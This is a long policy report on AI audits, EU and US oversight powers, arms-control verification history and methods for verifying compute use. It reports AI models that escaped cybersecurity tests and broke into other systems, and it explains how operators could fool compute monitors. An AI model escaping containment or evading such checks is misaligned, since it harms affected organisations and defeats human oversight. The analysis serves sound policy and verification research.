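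Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 might cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, though they could burden a new competitor.

The time an audit takes may burden a large company more than the expense. Engineers have to answer the auditor's questions, and a company that waits months for a result may fall behind its rivals. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the result can also go out of date almost immediately, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, once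 or twice a year, while automated checks monitor settings that change daily. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review, and an audit's conclusion would lapse if the conditions it was based on changed.

Companies also want to limit an audit's scope. A company can fairly object to letting outsiders read everything when they are checking one claim. But auditors often can't tell in advance which records matter, and a company that sets the scope can exclude the records that would reveal a problem. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen their inquiry as they learn more and would provide a quick way to settle disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

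### Access that companies can't refuse

So far, an American company can generally end an audit it dislikes by withholding access. The White House has persuaded SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to make a voluntary commitment to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

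The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the source code. It can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules for such models.

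The Commission may soon test these powers. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

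Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The companies' case for exemption would be strongest for a model they had never released. If the exemption applies, the Commission can inspect a finished product but may have little power over the stage of development where Apollo thinks the most serious problems can arise.

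A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). US bank supervisors already work inside the largest banks. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. Brundage and colleagues share some of that concern and would have private auditors do most of the work, under a public body that could set standards and revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also think giving one institution too much power over AI oversight is risky. Anthropic has a particular reason to worry about that risk, because Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling the company a supply chain risk, is a vice chair of the White House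 task force that negotiated the audit deadlines.

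## Arms control treaties with and without inspection

The European Commission can fine an AI company that refuses to open its records, but no institution can reliably do the same to a powerful state. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. States that agree to give up a weapon therefore have to penalize violations themselves, and they usually keep the right to withdraw from the treaty at short notice.

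| Agreement | Took effect | Main promise | Inspection | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | No biological weapons | None | Three months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 | No American or Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On site, until 2001 | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | No chemical weapons | Routine, plus "challenge" inspections at a member's request | 90 days |
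| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | Iran limits its nuclear programme and other states lift sanctions | International inspectors in Iran | No exit clause |

### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

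The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the laboratory, but the convention gave it no right to inspect the site. Much better evidence of the programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

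The treaty's wording left some room for argument, because members may grow dangerous germs to develop vaccines, but Biopreparat went far beyond that. The promise failed mainly because detection was so unlikely. The United States faced no inspectors either, yet it had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. American officials doubted the weapons had much military use, so they had little to gain by cheating.

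In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would miss determined cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets and its own research on defences against biological weapons.

### A breach that the United States saw but could not reverse

The INF Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections the two superpowers had ever accepted. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country. By June 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The right to inspect ended ten years later, as the treaty provided.

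In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that Russia had flown the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, then a shorter distance from a mobile one, so that neither test looked like a violation by itself. Russia replied that the missile's range was below 500 km and accused the United States of placing banned launchers in Europe. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile, but this did not persuade American officials, because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it.

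The United States spent more than four years on protests, meetings and sanctions against Russian companies while Russia deployed the missile. Washington withdrew from the treaty on August 2, 2019, and sixteen days later tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Withdrawal was the heaviest penalty available under the treaty, but it freed Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked. Some American officials wanted to be free of the limits anyway, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of this kind.

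In the deterrence condition, *p* was high, since the United States caught the alleged breach without inspectors, but the loss *L* was too small to deter it.

### Routine and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their chemical weapons and the relevant factories. Inspectors check these declarations and also visit civilian plants that handle chemicals with military uses. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared.

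Routine inspections can't find a stockpile at an undeclared site. To look for one, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, although it can cover unrelated equipment and limit access to sensitive rooms. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return. The power to demand one may still deter some cheating, but nobody has tested how well it works.

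Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had shipped the declared weapons material out of the country by June 2014. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty, held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which probably had little effect on its government. The United States had imposed a heavier penalty outside the treaty by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days of the 2017 attack.

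The inspectors helped remove far more of Syria's nerve agent than would have been removed under any promise alone, but they could verify only that Syria had given up what it had declared.

### Iran complied and the United States left

Iran reached its nuclear deal with six world powers in July 2015. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (a weapon typically needs about 90), keep no more than 300 kilograms of its enriched material, and cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

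The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the enrichment plants with cameras, seals and frequent visits, and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and both times it corrected the excess. President Trump nonetheless withdrew the United States on May 8, 2018, and restored sanctions. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Inspectors could not have resolved these objections by reporting on Iran's compliance.

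Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to break them openly. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and that month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

Inspectors did their job under the Iran nuclear deal, but anyone could see without inspections whether American sanctions were back. The United States could leave because the deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so one president could undo what another had agreed. The penalties were also unequal. Any of the other parties could respond to an Iranian violation by bringing back UN sanctions without facing a veto, as Britain, France and Germany did in 2025, while Iran could do little about an American violation except stop complying.

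### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

Governments reached an agreement in all four cases, but they usually don't. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to verify compliance may also see enough to help an attack. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

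The model has two states, one that may arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state either acts against the other, through war, sanctions or more weapons of its own, or offers to settle whatever the two are disputing. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher with inspectors than without. A successful attempt becomes known at once.

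A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict. If *S* is the total saving, the watching state can offer up to *S* as a reward for compliance, and withdraw the reward if it finds cheating. If *G* is what the other state gains from arming successfully, compared with being caught, it will comply when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

This leaves out the discount that the model applies to later rounds. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from an attempt. With *λ* = 0.2, *k* = 1, *S* = 10 and *G* = 40, the left side is 2 + 8*τ* and the right side is 7, so *τ* has to be at least 0.625. This works much like the deterrence condition, except that the penalty is losing the deal, so it can't exceed what the deal saves.

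The deal must also be safe for the state that admits the inspectors. As the level of inspection *τ* rises, the inspectors learn more about that state's bases and weaknesses, until the other state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. In the example, if this happens at *τ* = 0.8, any level from 0.625 up to 0.8 will support an agreement. If it happens at *τ* = 0.5, no level will, and the two states keep arming although both would prefer a deal.

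In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. If the watching state detects cheating immediately, the cheater gains nothing that it could not have gained by arming without a deal. An appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

The danger of inspection depends partly on what else is at the site. Enriching uranium for weapons takes a few large plants. Building the bomb takes much less space and could happen on almost any military base, so an inspector looking for bomb-making would have to visit many bases and would see other secrets at each. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the Iran deal provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Easy access to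 those bases might have given the United States a list of targets, and the bombing of Iran in 2025 suggests that this fear was reasonable.

### The historical evidence

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes but also protected Saddam from assassination. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

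Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site, and that an American-led team did establish after the invasion that the programs had stopped. That team worked in an occupied country, however, so its success does not show that any government would have let inspectors collect the same evidence.

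Between the two world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. They needed no inspectors for the ships, which took years to build in yards that spies and journalists could watch. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal how weak its forces were. The head of its navy ministry worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack.

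Cold War talks on freezing nuclear missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos from space. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed permanent inspection of only one production site on each side. At the Soviet site, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

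The INF talks come closest to a controlled comparison, because the countries and the missiles stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds, and Soviet leaders decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Without him, the new inspection plan may not have been enough to produce a treaty.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused 40 percent of the spending. Because the problem was sometimes severe in all of these rivalries, they think it is common enough to explain a substantial portion of all failures to control arms, and they call it the main impediment to arms control. That is a lot to infer from three settings,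 although they chose ones with very different periods, weapons and countries.

### Objections to the argument

Some critics think the real obstacle is political. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. But the model already assumes that the two sides want different things, and even bitter rivals should prefer to reach the same balance of power while spending less. Trachtenberg's objection works better against the model's assumption that both sides know what losses a conflict would bring and who would gain from it. If each expects to win an arms race, they may not expect an agreement to save them both anything.

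Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be willing in principle to make a deal before anyone designs inspections. At the time of writing, they did not seem willing. They may be unwilling because they expect the inspections to be unacceptable, in which case better procedures would help, or their leaders may have no interest in a deal on any terms.

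*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers a rival account, in which agreements succeeded when they served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. On this view, a state may refuse even a perfectly verifiable limit because it leads in the weapon it would have to give up. Coe and Vaynman would answer that such a state should still prefer to secure its lead cheaply through negotiation.

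The treaties described above also fit the theory unevenly. In the model, a deal without inspectors survives only if the watching state can detect cheating by itself. The United States could barely do that with Soviet germ laboratories, but the two governments signed anyway. If this doesn't count as a real deal because the Soviet Union never stopped arming, then the theory explains which agreements work but not which ones governments sign. The Iran deal is harder to explain. Inspections were good enough to show compliance and limited enough for Iran to accept, but the United States still left, mainly because a new president wanted different terms.

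### What the United States and China have agreed about AI

American and Chinese leaders agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went poorly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

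In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term President Trump prefers. Neither version commits either country to any limits.

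*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier proposed that each country notify the other of incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. Without a definition, a government that stays silent can always claim that nothing reportable happened. The other government could sometimes detect an incident, for instance if an escaped AI agent attacked computers in its territory, but it would have no way to learn of an accident inside a foreign laboratory.

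The understanding on military AI is vaguer still. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent described the result on television the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first promise is broader because it would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second would let the drone choose by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation.

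China's official account does not make clear which he meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but mentions no agreement about military decisions. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

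Even a precise version would be extremely hard to check. OpenAI would struggle to tell from its own logs whether an officer had really chosen a target, and a rival government would see only where the missile landed. The evidence would be in the attacker's command systems, which any military would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. An inspector who could read them would learn how the other side plans and fights, and the attacker could change the software as soon as the inspector left. This is a severe form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Counting the chips used to train AI models may be easier, since chips are physical objects, but it would not reveal who gave an order to fire.

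### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

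Outsiders can check whether a signatory has published an outside test, but they can't easily show that a missing test is a breach, because the words "where appropriate" let the signatory argue that none was needed. An incident alert is even harder to check if it goes only to other signatories. For the companies, the promise adds little to the audits and reports that some had already agreed to.

### The case for promises that nobody can check

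A declaration can still be useful if both sides would mostly want to keep it anyway. Generals don't want weapons that start wars without orders, so today they give up little by promising to keep people in charge. This makes *g* small or even negative in the deterrence condition, and neither side needs much monitoring. The American decision to give up biological weapons, for example, depended on low temptation rather than on inspectors.

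The incident channel has a similar justification. A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally broke into an American power company, both governments would benefit from a quick explanation. The United States could check that explanation against what it saw on its own networks instead of simply trusting it. The expert considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow measures such as this one.

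But a communication channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Declarations can also make later agreements easier. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The declaration may have helped produce the treaty, or both may have resulted from the same improvement in relations. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated the idea in Shenzhen without announcing any arms control talks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said their statement would not force countries to comply.

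*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recalls that in the 1990s many former supporters of binding arms control treaties turned to voluntary transparency and joint projects, which they thought could reduce nuclear dangers faster. Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI changes a great deal in a year.

A public promise also gives people something to cite when they learn of a breach. Because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it had to disguise its programme, and Britain and the United States could demand an explanation after Pasechnik defected. But they were able to do so only because one scientist chose to leave, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

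The promise to keep humans in charge could become a much greater military disadvantage. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, a military that insists on human approval may lose the use of the drone, while one that secretly lets the software decide can keep fighting. Its rival probably could not tell whether a human had approved the drone's actions.

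## Checking how AI chips are used under an international agreement

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months, so states could check a limit on training by counting chips. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore start with compute, the chips and processing operations that developers use to train and run models.

Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Electricity has so many uses that inspectors would have to look into businesses unrelated to AI, and an algorithm fits on a small drive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Developers, meanwhile, are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a search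 for large buildings might miss it.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that any agreement could hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while countries prepare defences. Their analysis covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, which is far more than a military would need to run one copy of a model to pick targets for a drone.

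### Declared and undeclared uses

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, each operator first confidentially declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it does with them. Inspectors then check that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

Suppose a country declares one data centre with 10,000 chips and reports that the chips spent April training a medical model. The other side would need to establish four things:

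- The chips really did train that model, in the way the country described.
- The model follows the agreement, for example by passing a required safety test.
- The chips did nothing else of any size in April.
- The country has no other large collection of chips.

Checking declared data centres, finding undeclared ones and testing models for safety each require their own evidence. Perfect records from a declared data centre are of little use if there is a second, undeclared one, and a complete map of the world's chips doesn't show what any of them computed. Safety testing raises a separate problem, because a model can pass a test that measures the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to others.

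### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group more than 20 methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four points by itself, so a country that evaded one would still have to evade the others.

| Layer | What it could show | Whom the parties must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, data and model each chip ran | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough against a state |
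| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Whoever builds, checks and guards the taps | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Whether power use, heat or other physical signals fit the declared work | Whoever builds the sensors and runs the computers that analyse the readings | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an employee knows about and reports | Employees, and the body that protects them | Could start fairly soon |
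| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | The interviewers' judgement | Could start fairly soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | The agency that reports it, since other countries can rarely check | Already in use |

Security features in the chips would give the most direct evidence. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job. But the chip's maker may be in the rival country, and the operator keeps the chip in its own building, where it has plenty of time to attack it. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

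Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices, which engineers can keep simple and attach to existing chips. A state would still worry that a rival's sensor was a listening device. To address this, the two sides could agree on one published design, scan every device and take apart a random sample.

The three layers that depend on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government would staff a secret project with people it considered loyal and could punish their families. The project might also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

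The six layers are also not fully separate. Taps and analog sensors would probably both send their data to the same kind of secure computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both.

### Adding up the operations

Compute accounting is the main way to check that declared chips did only the work inspectors have verified. Inspectors estimate how many operations a data centre could have performed, then subtract the operations used for that work. If too few remain for a forbidden training run, the data centre passes.

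Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that rate on average. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the month's total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 operations.

Suppose an operator's chips perform 10^25 operations in a month, the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. If the agreement banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations and inspectors had verified 95 percent of the month's work, about 5 × 10^23 operations would remain unverified, which is half the limit. But the operator could save its progress and continue the next month, reaching the limit in two months if the same share went unverified. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unverified operations over time.

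The 40 percent figure is the weak point. If the chips actually achieved 45 percent, they could have done another 1.3 × 10^24 operations that month, which by itself exceeds the limit. An operator that wanted to cheat would have a reason to understate its software's efficiency. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors could look for declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should, or for chips that drew more power than the declared jobs needed. Both tests require a good estimate of how fast an efficient engineer could have run the same job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

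### Re-running a random sample

Accounting also works only if the declared work took place. An operator could report a harmless training run that never happened and use the time for something else. To catch this, inspectors can rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust and check whether the results match.

Suppose the operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips divides a month's work into 30,000 segments and falsifies 300 of them, which frees 1 percent of the month's compute. Inspectors re-run each segment with a probability of 1 percent. The chance that they miss all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so they catch at least one about 95 percent of the time. They need only about 100 chips of the same type to keep up with the data centre.

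Sampling works best against large violations. If the operator falsified only 30 segments, the inspectors would catch it about 26 percent of the time. A run of 10^24 operations would require it to falsify 3,000 segments in this example, and the inspectors would almost certainly catch that.

These figures assume that the operator hands over its records, or irrevocably fixes them, before learning which segments the inspectors will pick. They also assume that the picks are random, the inspectors' own computers can be trusted, and a re-run always exposes a false segment. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If a re-run exposed a false segment only half the time, the 95 percent chance of detection would fall to about 78 percent. An operator might also construct records that pass a re-run without having done the original work, and researchers are still developing tests for this.

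Honest operators can also fail a check that re-runs segments of their training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training on two types of chip can produce different models even with the same data, data order and random starting point. Tiny rounding differences build up over billions of steps. Inspectors could accept results that are merely close, but widening the margin to reduce false alarms also makes some cheating possible. If 1 percent of honest segments failed, 300 re-runs a month would lead to about three accusations against an innocent country.

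The parties would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, and only later a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty.

### Prototypes and tests in 2026

Demand for verification tools grew in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo has an interest in this request because it works on verification technology, but several groups have since published designs or results in this area.

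*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an analog sensor that measures the electric current supplied to a GPU, the type of chip that most AI developers use. Kimpson put a coil around the GPU's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model, or doing inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Kimpson then fitted a detector to only the permitted activities, idling and inference. The detector flags anything that doesn't resemble them, so it doesn't need examples of cheating.

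The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, after a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with a separate detector on each of 10,000 chips would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and react only when many detectors went off together, since a large training run uses many chips. Nobody knows yet how well that would work in a real data centre, where operators run far more varied jobs.

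The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector sounded an alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, which any inspector would notice. When the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, or otherwise verify it, before relying on the sensor.

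Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a network tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data, and an auditor can later request a random portion of it. Random sampling needs fixed records, and the hashes provide them because a cleaner version substituted by the operator wouldn't match.

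The taps supply raw evidence but do not establish whether the declared jobs comply. An April version of the work, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), leaves that judgment to others and does not cover hidden chips.

A third prototype, FlashProve, uses mathematics instead of guarded hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how it lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so proving a random 1 percent of responses would add 70 to 95 percent to the computation needed to answer. A proof about one response also doesn't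 rule out training on the company's other chips.

Kimpson's sensor and FlashProve both suit an agreement under which chips may run approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest among researchers in building tools for that kind of agreement first, but warns against putting nearly all effort into it. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Governments may reject a complete halt to training but accept a cap. If the only working tools were for a halt, negotiators could not offer those governments a cap that can be verified.

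On November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that can be checked, and discuss three approaches they consider complementary, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. An inspector's visit seems to belong under oversight, FlashProve under proof, and taps or chip features under infrastructure.

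Combining the approaches makes sense because they fail in different ways. An inspector can be bribed or misled, a proof covers only the claim it was written for, and a device can have a hidden flaw. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. That may matter as much as any single prototype, since neither government is likely to accept a black box designed by the other. They write that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

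### Checking without learning secrets

AI looks like a bad case of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which inspectors who see enough to verify compliance also see enough to do harm. The files that would show how a data centre was used include the model's weights, the training methods and customers' data, and the same building might also be used for military work.

Software may offer inspectors a way around the problem that was not available to missile inspectors. As an article on Lawfare explains, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. The inspecting country might learn that a model had passed a safety test without seeing the model. States could then accept some agreements that ordinary inspections would make too dangerous.

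Baker and colleagues describe one way to do this with ordinary computers. The inspecting country supplies a small cluster and guards the machines, so it knows they run the tests as intended. The host country guards the room around them and controls everything that leaves it. The host's files go in, and only short results such as "pass" or "fail" come out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies a similar idea to records from network taps. The operator stores the evidence until an inspector asks for a random part of it, then enters that part into a secure environment that reveals only what the two sides agreed on beforehand. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, except for some analog components that both can inspect.

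Very little information could escape this way. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits, far too few to steal a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up 8 trillion bits if each parameter is stored at 8 bits. A few bits can still be sensitive if the question is whether a model can design missiles, so the host would want to approve the questions as well as count the answers. But if the host knows the questions in advance, it can prepare the model for them.

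Some facts are hard to conceal with software. Declaring a data centre reveals its location, and an enemy could then bomb it. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Defences and the threat of retaliation protected those bases. A commercial data centre has fewer defences, although the threat of retaliation could protect it too.

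Confidential checks also help less with finding hidden chips, because cryptography cannot stop an inspector inside a military base from seeing what else is there.

### When the monitor is also an off switch

Engineers could design chips that not only record what they run but also refuse forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly receive a digital licence confirming that their owner is complying. Baker and colleagues call such chips compliance-locked. They would partly solve the problem of hidden data centres, because a secret cluster without licences would soon be useless. They would also provide operational control, so the parties would depend less on penalties that nobody may be willing to impose.

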